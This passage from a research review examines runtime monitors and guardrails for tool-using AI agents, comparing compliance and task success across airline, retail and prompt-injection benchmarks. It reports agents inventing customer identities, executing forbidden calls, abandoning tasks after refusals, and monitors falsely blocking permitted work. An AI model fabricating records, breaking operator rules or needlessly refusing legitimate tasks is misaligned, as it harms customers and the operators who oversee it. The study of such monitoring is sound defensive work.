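The third premise is enough to show that the monitor leaves the agent's best compliant result unchanged. The first two premises imply that the agent's worst results improve.

There is a formal version of this step for the shields described earlier. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies planners in environments where the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes are known. It restates a result from Alshiekh and colleagues that if the rules tolerate no risk of a violation, a single shield can make every planner safe without changing any planner that was already safe.

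Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can guarantee both in general once the rules tolerate some probability of a violation. Suppose an airline accepts violations in up to half of all conversations, an unrealistically high limit that keeps the arithmetic simple. Half the conversations are about refunds and half are about upgrades, and in each the planner can obey the rules or take a forbidden shortcut. A planner that takes the shortcut on either topic alone stays within the limit, but one that takes it on both breaks the rules in every conversation.

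The monitor observes one conversation at a time, so it can't distinguish these planners. It has to block at least one of the two shortcuts, refund or upgrade, and whichever it blocks, it interferes with the planner that takes only that one. The first step of the argument therefore works best for absolute rules.

The second step concerns what the agent does, because the planner may not find a compliant plan even when one is available. If the planner finds one after a refusal (premise 4) and has the resources to carry it out (premise 5), the agent reaches the result that the first step showed was still available.

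### Where each premise can fail

Nobody can be sure they have found every route by which an agent affects the world. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system that checks the actions of many different agents, limits its guarantee to actions that pass through its own wrappers and hooks. Some harm requires no tool call. For example, Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can't stop an agent from giving a patient a manipulated diagnosis in its reply.

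The compliance claim is best limited to the effects the monitor covers. An airline, for example, can use a monitor to guarantee that no cancellation or refund breaks its rules, whatever the agent writes to the customer. If the monitor doesn't cover an effect, it can't guarantee compliance there, but this doesn't reduce the agent's capability.

The second premise fails when nobody has written the relevant rule. A rule requiring a successful customer lookup before any change to an order would have allowed the John Doe run, because the lookup succeeded. Sah and colleagues propose a further check that rejects any identifier the agent didn't obtain earlier in the session.

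An incomplete set of rules is usually better than none, but Kaptein and colleagues warn that a constraint can push an agent onto a path nobody anticipated, which could be worse than the one it blocked. Dantas and colleagues interpret the invented identities as an example of this, with agents looking for a way around a block. That interpretation is doubtful, since the John Doe agent had no monitor. It invented a customer because the real one was uncooperative.

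Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that enforcing the written rules completely doesn't show that they are the right ones. They add that blocking more isn't automatically safer, because a refusal can withhold a warning or a remedy. For instance, a monitor that stops a coding agent from editing login code might also stop it from fixing a security hole there.

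The third premise fails whenever the monitor blocks a permitted action. Some of these false blocks come from badly written rules, which people can fix, but others are harder to avoid. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can stop every forbidden sequence of actions and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which sequences are forbidden. An algorithm can easily do this for "no cancellation after 24 hours", but not in general for "deploy no program that would ever delete a customer's record", because no algorithm can work out what every program will eventually do. A monitor that enforces the second rule without exception must also block infinitely many permitted sequences. The airline can avoid this problem by having the monitor watch the program as it runs and block any attempt to delete a customer's record.

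Legitimate work can also look exactly like an attack, as when a transfer the user requested looks just like a transfer to a thief. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, reports that its gate reduced ordinary task success by up to 76 percentage points in settings where this happens.

Rules that are reasonable individually can also block too much together. In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, each rule j gives an action a probability πⱼ of being a violation, and the monitor combines them as

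v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ).

If 20 rules each give an action a 2% probability of being a violation, the combined score is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A monitor that blocks anything above 30% would block this action, even though no single rule scored it above 2%. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, and checking the log before turning on enforcement. This can't make an undecidable rule exact, but it should catch most careless mistakes.

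The fourth premise is probably the weakest. Reddy and colleagues describe an airline task in which their gate correctly refused an action, but in all five attempts the agent kept running into the refusal until it failed. Agents can also give up too soon. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for coding agents, reviewers found that 55 of 300 runs lost legitimate work after an intervention, mainly because the agent abandoned tasks it could still have done.

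Dantas and colleagues suggest a reason, which they call an untested hypothesis. Refusals may be rare in a model's training data, so a refusal puts the planner in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes, and each mistake makes the situation less familiar. If a planner makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps, it makes about Tε errors when they don't compound, but the number can grow in proportion to T²ε when they do. With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, and ignoring constants, compounding raises the number of errors from 0.2 to 4.

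Even a good planner can't recover from a dead end. The customer who wanted to switch flights lost his old booking before the monitor refused his payment card, and no re-planning could restore it. One solution is for the monitor to look ahead. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes the ideal, a controller that allows as much as safety permits and never runs out of allowed actions. The system in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) estimates the chance of a violation within the next three steps and intervenes early if it is too high. Even then, an allowed action isn't necessarily useful. For example, the airline's agent can always apologise without breaking a rule, but this doesn't book a flight.

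The fifth premise holds for coded checks, which often take milliseconds, but not for every design. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, agents with a model-based verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. If a task normally takes 40,000 tokens and the harness stops every run at 100,000, a 2.8-fold increase would raise the task's requirement to 112,000 tokens, and a compliant run would fail even though the monitor never refused an action.

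Part of that overhead came from a separate planning stage, so the verifier didn't cause all of it. The operator can also raise the limit, in which case the monitor costs money but doesn't reduce capability. But some limits can't be raised this way, such as a customer's patience or the time before a collision.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose an airline's agent attempts 100 tasks. Without a monitor, it completes 60 safely and 20 with a violation, and it fails the other 20 without breaking any rules. The airline then adds a monitor with correct rules, which blocks the violations in all 20 tasks that the agent had completed unsafely. In eight of these tasks the planner finds a permitted way to finish, and in the other 12 it fails.

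Now suppose one rule is the faulty translation described earlier, which required a covered reason, such as illness, for every cancellation. If 12 of the 60 safe successes were legitimate cancellations for other reasons, the monitor also blocks those.

| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Failure | Total success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Monitor with correct rules | 68 | 0 | 32 | 68 |
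| Monitor with one bad rule | 56 | 0 | 44 | 56 |

With correct rules, total success falls by 12 while safe success rises by 8, so the monitor would seem to make the agent worse if only total success were measured. With the bad rule, safe success drops below its original level. The peak also falls, because the rule blocks legitimate cancellations.

In general, if S is the number of safe successes without a monitor, U the number of unsafe ones, r the share of unsafe successes that the planner turns into safe ones, and b the number of safe successes lost to the monitor, then

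safe successes with the monitor = S + rU − b.

Here rU = 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the gain disappears once the monitor stops the agent from completing eight tasks it used to complete safely.

A monitor with a bad rule may still be worth having, depending on how much harm a violation does. If each completed task is worth 1 and each violation does v of harm, the airline gets 80 − 20v without a monitor and 56 with the flawed one, so the flawed monitor is better than none when v is greater than 1.2. With correct rules, the monitor is better than none when v is greater than 0.6. A free seat change might do the airline less harm than that, but a leaked passport scan would do far more.

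Kaptein and colleagues frame the trade-off as maximising the value of completed tasks while keeping expected violations within a fixed budget. A monitor that refuses every action would stay within any budget but complete no tasks, so a compliance result means little unless task performance is reported with it.

The result also depends on how a benchmark scores violations. If a forbidden action leaves the database wrong, the benchmark already counts the 20 unsafe runs as failures. Total success without the monitor is then 60 instead of 80, and the same monitor raises it to 68. Reddy and colleagues and *NOMOS* both use this to explain why their gates raised success on airline tasks. The same monitor can therefore appear to improve an agent on one benchmark and harm it on another.

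### Would better models make monitors unnecessary?

A model that always obeyed the policy would gain nothing from a monitor and could lose some successes to false blocks. The benefit shrinks well before that point, because the monitor's precision falls as the agent improves. Suppose a better model completes 90 tasks safely and five with a violation. If the planner still recovers 40% of the time, the monitor adds two safe successes. If it also wrongly stops three of the 90, safe successes fall from 90 to 89.

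Even current models break rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when given the policy, still executed forbidden calls in 13–15% of episodes designed to provoke violations. Such episodes are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, but an attacker can create them at will.

Compliance also doesn't reliably improve with capability. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests conduct in conversation rather than tool calls, found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra broke more of its requirements than the less capable Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 at disclosing its identity. An airline that relied on the model alone would have to retest every requirement with each new release, whereas a coded rule stays the same when the model changes.

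Even a very low violation rate may be too high. A model that breaks a rule once in 10,000 conversations will break it about 100 times in a million. Reddy and colleagues argue that a gate, by contrast, blocks a known forbidden action every time its check applies.

People also give better models more to do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that it can be harder to decide how much authority to give a more capable agent. An agent that negotiates contracts can do more damage with one violation than an agent that changes seat assignments, so the worst case can get worse even while the average improves.

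A stronger planner should also be better at finding a permitted route after a refusal, which makes the fourth premise more plausible. Better models and monitors therefore partly complement each other. It seems sensible to retire rules one at a time, when the log contains no recent attempts to break them and a mistake would be easy to fix. Rules against rare but disastrous actions should probably stay.

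### Safe actions and safe tasks

A monitor judges one proposed action at a time, but people care about the whole task. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines safety drift as a run in which

safe(aₜ | contextₜ) = true for every step t,

but the run as a whole violates a safety property. Its example is the familiar one of an agent that reads a sensitive document and then sends an email.

This is a serious objection to monitors that ignore earlier steps, but it is much weaker against monitors like FORGE, which keep a record of what the agent has read. The same approach works for drift, where harm builds up gradually, as long as somebody writes a rule for it. If refunds above $100 need approval, an agent could issue ten refunds of $90 without asking anyone, but a rule that applied the $100 limit to the total would stop it at the second.

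A run can also have no violations and still be useless to the customer. Dantas and colleagues distinguish action-level safety, which most monitors check, from task-level safety, which requires the agent to obey the rules and complete the task correctly. The first three premises support only action-level safety. Sah and colleagues found with two small models that a monitor can intercept nearly every forbidden action while the agent completes hardly any tasks safely.

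Omissions are harder for a monitor to handle. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The agent changed the login code and stopped once the tests of the new feature passed. No single action was forbidden, but the agent never added a server check to reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie kept working after it should have expired.

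Such omissions seem to be common. Feng and colleagues looked at coding runs that had passed their functional tests. A model reviewed the unsafe ones and found missing safety steps in 57% of all GLM-5.3's runs and forbidden actions in 30%. Writing secure code is an unusually demanding test, though, and an airline agent that only changes bookings probably has fewer ways to miss a necessary step.

As with the refund confirmation, a monitor can only refuse a later action that depends on the missing work. For example, it could block the agent from merging the login code until a test shows that the server rejects an expired cookie. Somebody still has to realise that the test is needed. Feng and colleagues tested 14 existing models, and the best identified fewer than half of the missing steps.

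## What experiments show about compliance and task success

Several research groups have tested the argument by running an agent on the same tasks with and without a monitor. The monitor's effect on task success ranged from a gain of 44 percentage points to a loss of about 50. The studies differ in the agent's tools, the planner's strength, the quality of the rules and what counts as a success.

### Four checks on an airline agent

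Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini five times on each of the 50 airline tasks in tau2-bench, first without checks and then with four checks written in code. The checks block cancellations of ineligible tickets, baggage changes that break the allowance rules, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hasn't read. Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2).

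The researchers repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task. Success rose by 12.3 points, from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the first result was almost certainly not due to lucky runs. But the repeat used the same 50 tasks, and they had chosen the four checks while working with this model, so the gain might be smaller on new requests.

A check can affect a run only by refusing something, so the gain should appear mainly in tasks where that happened:

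| Tasks | Without checks | With checks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check refused something (26) | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 points |
| No check refused anything (24) | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 points |

Weighting the two gains by the number of tasks gives the overall figure:

(26 × 19.2 + 24 × 5.0) / 50 = 12.4 points.

The interval for the second group is −5.0 to 14.2, so that group's increase is probably due to chance. Excluding the group, the checks added 25 successes in 250 runs, or 10 percentage points.

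The agent also became more consistent. With checks, it succeeded in all five attempts on 13 of the 50 tasks, up from 4 without them. In one task, much like the running example, the customer lies to get an ineligible booking cancelled. Agents with the checks passed it in 16 of 16 runs across several models and settings, while agents without them passed at most one in 16.

With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The interval for this gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and the researchers didn't repeat the test. The pattern was similar, though, with success doubling from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where a check refused something and slipping from 76.9% to 74.4% on the other 32.

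### Which checks helped

Reddy and colleagues also audited each check, including a fifth that they left out of the main experiment. They counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's answer key didn't contain the refused call. They also removed each check in turn from the set of five and measured the change in success.

| Check | Refusals | Correct | Precision | Change in success when removed |
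|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Cheapest fare class (left out) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

They conclude that the cancellation check produced nearly all of the 12-point gain. Its perfect record makes this plausible, but the removal test supports it only weakly, because removing the check lowered success by 2 points rather than about 12. Removing the passenger check raised success, even though that check was never wrong. Changes this small could easily be noise, since success moved by 5 points on tasks where no check did anything.

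The baggage check, which was part of the main experiment, was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. The set of checks as a whole still helped, so an airline that looked only at the overall gain would have kept the baggage check.

With GPT-5.2, success fell on three tasks where the checks refused an action. GPT-4o mini still never completed the task mentioned earlier, in which it kept getting the same refusal.

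The researchers also tried checks where they expected no benefit. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, success went from 40 of 64 runs to 37 with the checks. The difference could be chance, and most of it is explained by a bug that made the checks refuse corrected calls the tools would have accepted. On a separate benchmark of function calls, a check that the called function existed refused no calls in 200 tasks, and success went from 52.5% to 51.0%. Both results fit the view that coded checks help where tools are permissive and add little elsewhere.

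The size of the gain also depends on which tasks a study includes. On eight airline tasks chosen because they provoke this kind of violation, the same checks raised success by 30 points. The gain should be much smaller for a company whose customers seldom ask for things the rules forbid.

Reddy and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the block from the effect of the reason that came with it.

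### Stronger planners on the same tasks

Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE, their Datalog monitor, on the same 50 airline tasks and on 114 retail tasks. They used three strong models and four runs per task. All agents had the policy in their prompts, with or without the monitor.

| Model | Airline, no monitor | Airline, FORGE | Retail, no monitor | Retail, FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
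| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The GPT-5.2 row makes it less likely that Reddy and colleagues' unrepeated result was a fluke, though it isn't an exact replication. A different team, using different rules and a different simulated customer, started from nearly the same level and found a somewhat larger gain.

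The gain on airline tasks also came from those where the monitor refused an action. FORGE refused at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and average success in those 33 rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117, it stayed at 84.8%. FORGE refused Gemini's actions on only two airline tasks, and Gemini did better on those, so its small overall decline came from tasks where FORGE refused nothing.

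These planners usually recovered from refusals. Of the 68 airline runs with a refusal, 52 still succeeded, as did 108 of the 131 retail runs with one. This supports the fourth premise, that the planner can find a permitted route, at least for strong models and rules that Palumbo and colleagues wrote carefully. The monitor added less than 7% to running time and less than 4% to the cost of the models.

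However, the scores include some unsafe successes, because tau2-bench misses violations that don't change the final database. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 unmonitored retail runs in which the agent looked up product information before confirming the customer's identity, and 13 of these received full marks. Preventing such a lookup therefore doesn't raise a monitor's score.

Agents recovered most easily when the refusal specified the next step. In a system that uses several agents to assess drug side effects, each agent needed approval before querying a government database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, because each refusal included the name of the tool to call for approval. All 15 runs reached the right answer with or without FORGE, but FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

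### When a violation counts as a failure

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, the solver-based monitor, on the original tau-bench. They measured safe success, counting a run as a success only if the agent completed the task and broke no rule.

Agent-C raised average compliance to 100% for both closed models tested, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Average safe success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Because Agent-C guarantees compliance with the rules it enforces, the more informative result is that safe success didn't fall.

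The average compliance figures match the detailed results only if they include 34 extra tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. On ordinary tasks, unmonitored Sonnet obeyed the rules in 93% of retail runs and 70% of airline runs. The averages for safe success are higher than the detailed results imply. If each ordinary task counts equally, safe success rises from about 66% to 69% for Sonnet and from 61% to 64% for GPT-5, so the gains are closer to three points for both models.

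| Model | Retail, no monitor | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no monitor | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

The weakest model, Qwen3-8B, gained the most. It broke a rule in more than three-quarters of its unmonitored retail runs, so it had many violations to correct. Its gain also depended on how Agent-C re-plans. Retail success was 42.1% when the system regenerated only the faulty part of a call, and 36.5% when it had to resend the whole prompt.

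Sonnet's airline result is less impressive. It broke a rule in 30% of unmonitored airline runs, and Agent-C prevented all of those violations, but safe success rose by only 1.5 points. Most of the runs that became compliant must still have failed the task. This may be partly because some of the benchmark's airline answer keys conflict with the policy, as noted earlier.

The monitor mattered most when the customer asked for something forbidden. Without the monitor, Sonnet carried out the full harmful request in 5 of 17 such retail tasks, compared with none when it used Agent-C.

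Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each call. With Qwen3-32B as the retail agent, DynaGuard raised compliance from 37.7% to 77.1%, but safe success fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. With the same planner and tasks, Agent-C reached 53.3% safe success. In the airline setting, DynaGuard left Qwen3-32B's safe success almost unchanged and improved that of a smaller Qwen model. A model-based checker can therefore make an agent more compliant but less useful, though it doesn't always.

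### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah et al., March 2026) is the study that most often conflicts with the optimistic results. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the original tau-bench in three arrangements. In the first, the model calls tools directly. The second adds a planning step and a verifier that judges each proposed action on general grounds. The third also includes policy rules in the verifier's instructions. The same model plans, acts and verifies.

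When the verifier refuses an action, it gives a reason and the model tries again. After three refusals in one turn, the system accepts the last proposal. Each arrangement attempted 165 tasks three times with each model, for a total of 2,970 runs. The table gives total success, with safe success in brackets:

| Model and setting | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
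| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the proposals that broke a rule, yet safe success never exceeded 5.3%. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without one. GPT-OSS-20B's average airline run grew from 32,500 tokens to 90,100 in the third arrangement. Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers can identify violations but agents can't find compliant alternatives.

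The table is weaker evidence against monitors than that suggests. The safe success rate was at most 2.6% without a verifier, so the agents had almost no safe successes to lose, and adding a verifier didn't lower the rate in any of the four settings. The experiment shows that this verifier was expensive and created few safe successes.

The verifier was unlikely to stop the most common violation, the use of invented or untraceable identifiers. The audit found these in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs and found no other kind of violation there. The invented customer John Doe entered through a lookup tool, and the published verifier prompt requires the verifier to always approve tools for finding customers. This is a gap in the rules, so it provides little evidence about whether agents can re-plan. The 94% interception rate presumably leaves out most of these violations, since otherwise it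 would be hard to explain why nearly every success was unsafe.

The audit may also be too strict. In an example from Sah and colleagues, a customer tells GPT-OSS-20B that he booked ten hours ago. The verifier refuses the cancellation because the record has an earlier date, and the agent explains the policy and transfers him to a human. They present this as a safe recovery with full marks. But their results list no safe successes for that model in the airline setting with that verifier, so either the example came from a different set of runs or the audit found a violation in it.

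### Would more retries have helped?

Accepting the third refused proposal lets a violation through, but this mattered very little in practice. Sah and colleagues found 2,414 sequences of consecutive refusals, and more than 95% contained just one refusal. Only 28 runs reached three refusals in a turn, and only one of these succeeded. When the researchers rescored the data as if the third refusal had ended the run, the success rate changed in just one condition, from 21.4% to 21.2%.

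The paper also argues that a higher limit wouldn't have helped. In the 28 stuck runs, the verifier returned the same reason all three times, so the agent was repeating its mistake.

A single refusal didn't seem to do much harm either. Agents succeeded in 21.3% of runs without refusals or tool errors, 18.7% of runs with refusals only, and 7.7% of runs with both. Harder tasks probably produce more refusals and errors, so refusals may not have caused even these differences. The paper's low recovery rates, from about 21% to almost zero, look much less alarming given that agents succeeded in only 21.3% of runs where nothing went wrong. Some of these rates also come from very small samples, and one of the zeros is based on just three refusals.

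The limit on conversation length doesn't explain the failures either. In a separate test on retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's success rose from 3.2% to 5.2% when the limit went from 15 turns to 30, and longer limits, up to 80 turns, brought no further improvement. But in the main experiment, the same model had scored about 21% on retail tasks with a 15-turn limit. Sah and colleagues attribute the difference to random behaviour by the simulated customer, which was played by a small 7-billion-parameter model. If that randomness can move success from 21% to 3%, small differences between the arrangements are very weak evidence that one works better than another.

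### Plans, and three monitors without them

He and colleagues tested Soteria, which verifies a plan before the agent acts and also checks each call. Their November 2026 paper covers the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in tau2-bench, plus 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark that includes work with files and documents. Each of four models tried each task once. These are the results for the strongest and for one of the smaller models:

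| Model and tasks | No guardrail: total success | No guardrail: safe success | Soteria: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

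Soteria had no violations with any model, but as with Agent-C, the monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used to count violations. The researchers corrected some of these rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the rules fit these tasks better than they would fit new tasks.

The retail gain for Opus 4.6 is the largest in any of these studies, but its starting point is suspiciously low. In Palumbo and colleagues' experiment, the older Opus 4.5 completed 88.4% of the same number of tau2-bench retail tasks without a monitor. The Soteria tests by He and colleagues used a low reasoning-effort setting, and other parts of the setup may have differed too. Soteria may have restored performance that this setup had suppressed. That is still useful to anyone running a model cheaply, but it doesn't show that plan verification would add 44 points to an agent that already works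 well.

The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time on airline tasks to separate their effects. With verified plans and ready-made sub-plans but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of tasks, of which only 38% were safe. Adding the monitor left total success at 62% and made all of it safe. For GPT-5.4-mini, the monitor raised total success from 54% to 60% and safe success from 50% to 60%. These are single runs of 50 tasks, but the results fit the argument for monitors when the planner has a good alternative.

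The paper's comparison systems are a useful test of monitors without verified plans. One was NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model as the judge. The others were AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which check coded rules or contracts. Across four models and three sets of tasks, this gives 36 comparisons with an unguarded agent. Counting them from the published results:

| Tasks | Safe success rose | Unchanged | Fell |
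|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Retail | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Toolathlon | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Many of the differences are only a task or two, and He and colleagues had no reason to tune their competitors' systems. But the overall pattern suggests that not every monitor helps. Opus 4.6's safe success on retail tasks fell from 46.5% without a monitor to between 29.8% and 38.6%, depending on the monitor. Monitors did best on the airline tasks, where the tools are most permissive.

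Soteria lowered total success on Toolathlon for two models. Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them safely. With Soteria it completed eight, all safely, so it gained three safe completions but finished five fewer tasks overall. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and some users would accept an occasional unchecked file to have five more tasks finished.

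### The price of stopping attacks

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE against prompt injection on AgentDojo, with much less favourable results. GPT-4o attempted 97 ordinary tasks and 949 under attack in each of five rounds. Every configuration below repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which already helps the agent ignore planted instructions.

| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
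|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, judging the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, judging each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The first FORGE policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, which prevents most of the useful work in an office where every email is untrusted. The second policy traces the source of each argument in an action. It can allow the agent to send an email after reading an untrusted document, as long as the recipient's address came from the user or a trusted record. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the monitor uses the file listing to identify that file and blocks the deletion of any other.

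The finer policy nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with almost the same security. Even so, enforcing it lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks, which involved no attack, by 21 points. The monitor refused at least one action in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and agents completed only 36 of those. Most of these refusals were probably false blocks, so the third premise, that compliant runs pass through unchanged, is far from true here.

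Whether this is worth it depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose one task in 100 contains an attack, each completed task is worth 1, and each successful attack does v of harm. Using the last row and the first, the monitor is worth having if

0.01 × 13.2 × v > 0.99 × 21.2 + 0.01 × 8.7,

which gives v > 160, roughly. A bank might well think that one fraudulent transfer is worse than 160 unfinished errands, but a user who only wants restaurant recommendations would not.

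The security figure slightly understates the monitor's performance, because one AgentDojo test counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts the forbidden calls, even if they never run. Without those cases, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs. All the remaining successes came from a task where the attacker wants the agent to recommend a certain hotel, which the agent can do in its reply without calling a tool.

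Monitoring doesn't always cause a large loss of useful work. Hempel and colleagues' KAIROS, which defers uncertain actions and asks a second model about them, completed about as many ordinary AgentDojo tasks as an undefended agent, though it let through somewhat more attacks and used a different planner.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Checker | Planner | Message after a refusal | Effect |
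|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Four coded checks | GPT-4o mini | Reason | Airline success 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | The same checks | GPT-5.2 | Reason | Airline success 61.2% → 71.6% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, customer service | Datalog rules | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reason, often with a next step | Airline success 74.7% → 81.5%; retail 86.3% → 87.4% |
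| Palumbo and colleagues, prompt injection | Datalog rules about data sources | GPT-4o | Reason | Attack success 14.1% → 0.9%; ordinary tasks 83.7% → 62.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Solver | Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | New attempt, then possible reasons | Safe success 71.8% → 75.2%; 66.1% → 70.6% |
| Sah and colleagues | Language model with policy rules | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B | Rule and reason | Safe success 0–2.6% → 0–4.7%; 2.0–2.8 times the tokens |
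| He and colleagues | Verified plan and coded monitor | Four models, up to Opus 4.6 | Reason and remaining plan | Safe success up by 5 to 44 points |

Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement, as in the example with 100 tasks. An airline run that makes a forbidden change usually counts as a failure even without a monitor. On Toolathlon, an agent can break a rule and still produce the right result, so a refusal can turn a success into a failure.

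The tools matter for a similar reason. On retail tasks, Reddy and colleagues found no gain, Palumbo and colleagues found a gain of about one point, and the three monitors without plans nearly always made agents worse. Agent-C did improve retail agents, probably because Kamath and colleagues also counted violations that retail tools don't prevent, such as opening an order before confirming the customer's identity.

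Agent-C is a counterexample to the idea that small models explain the verifier tax. With it, Qwen3-8B reached about 40% safe success on the same benchmark, despite being smaller than either of Sah and colleagues' models. However, it started from a higher level and talked to a simulated customer played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The more important difference is probably that Agent-C's rules required a successful customer lookup, checked against the owner of the order, and its checker applied them the same way every time.

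Model-based checkers can also help. PolicyGuard, described earlier, uses a language model as its judge and raised success for all three agents tested with it, which were much stronger than those in *The Verifier Tax*. A judge that is the same model as the agent is likely to share its weaknesses, so a capable model may be able to check itself where a small one can't.

The studies in the table don't isolate the effect of the violation message. ActPlane and ARGUS do, and in both, a better explanation helped some agents a lot when the blocking stayed the same. Some of the gains in the table may therefore come from good advice in the message. Soteria gives the most guidance, so its gains probably depend on that advice more than the others do.

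### How strong the evidence is

In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of most of their main findings as very low. They also noted that nobody had replicated the verifier-tax result. That warning seems fair, because the study used two small models, had almost no safe successes to begin with, and involved a customer who may be unreliable. DynaGuard's retail result points in the same direction, but it used a different checker and different models.

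The positive results are somewhat better supported. Two teams that wrote their rules independently found a gain for GPT-5.2 on the same airline tasks, and a repeat three times the size of the original confirmed the GPT-4o mini result. But nearly all of this evidence comes from one family of customer-service tests. In most cases the people who built the monitor also wrote its rules and ran the evaluation, and they often improved the rules using the same tasks they tested on.

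The planners are also no longer the strongest available, since none of these five studies tested a model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Refusals were already uncommon with the best planners tested, occurring in only 68 of FORGE's 600 airline runs, so a monitor could do little to raise a better model's average success on ordinary tasks. Requests that encourage the agent to break a rule would be a more informative test. Claude Sonnet 5's results in *AgentPolicyForge*, described earlier, suggest that a monitor would still have violations to prevent.
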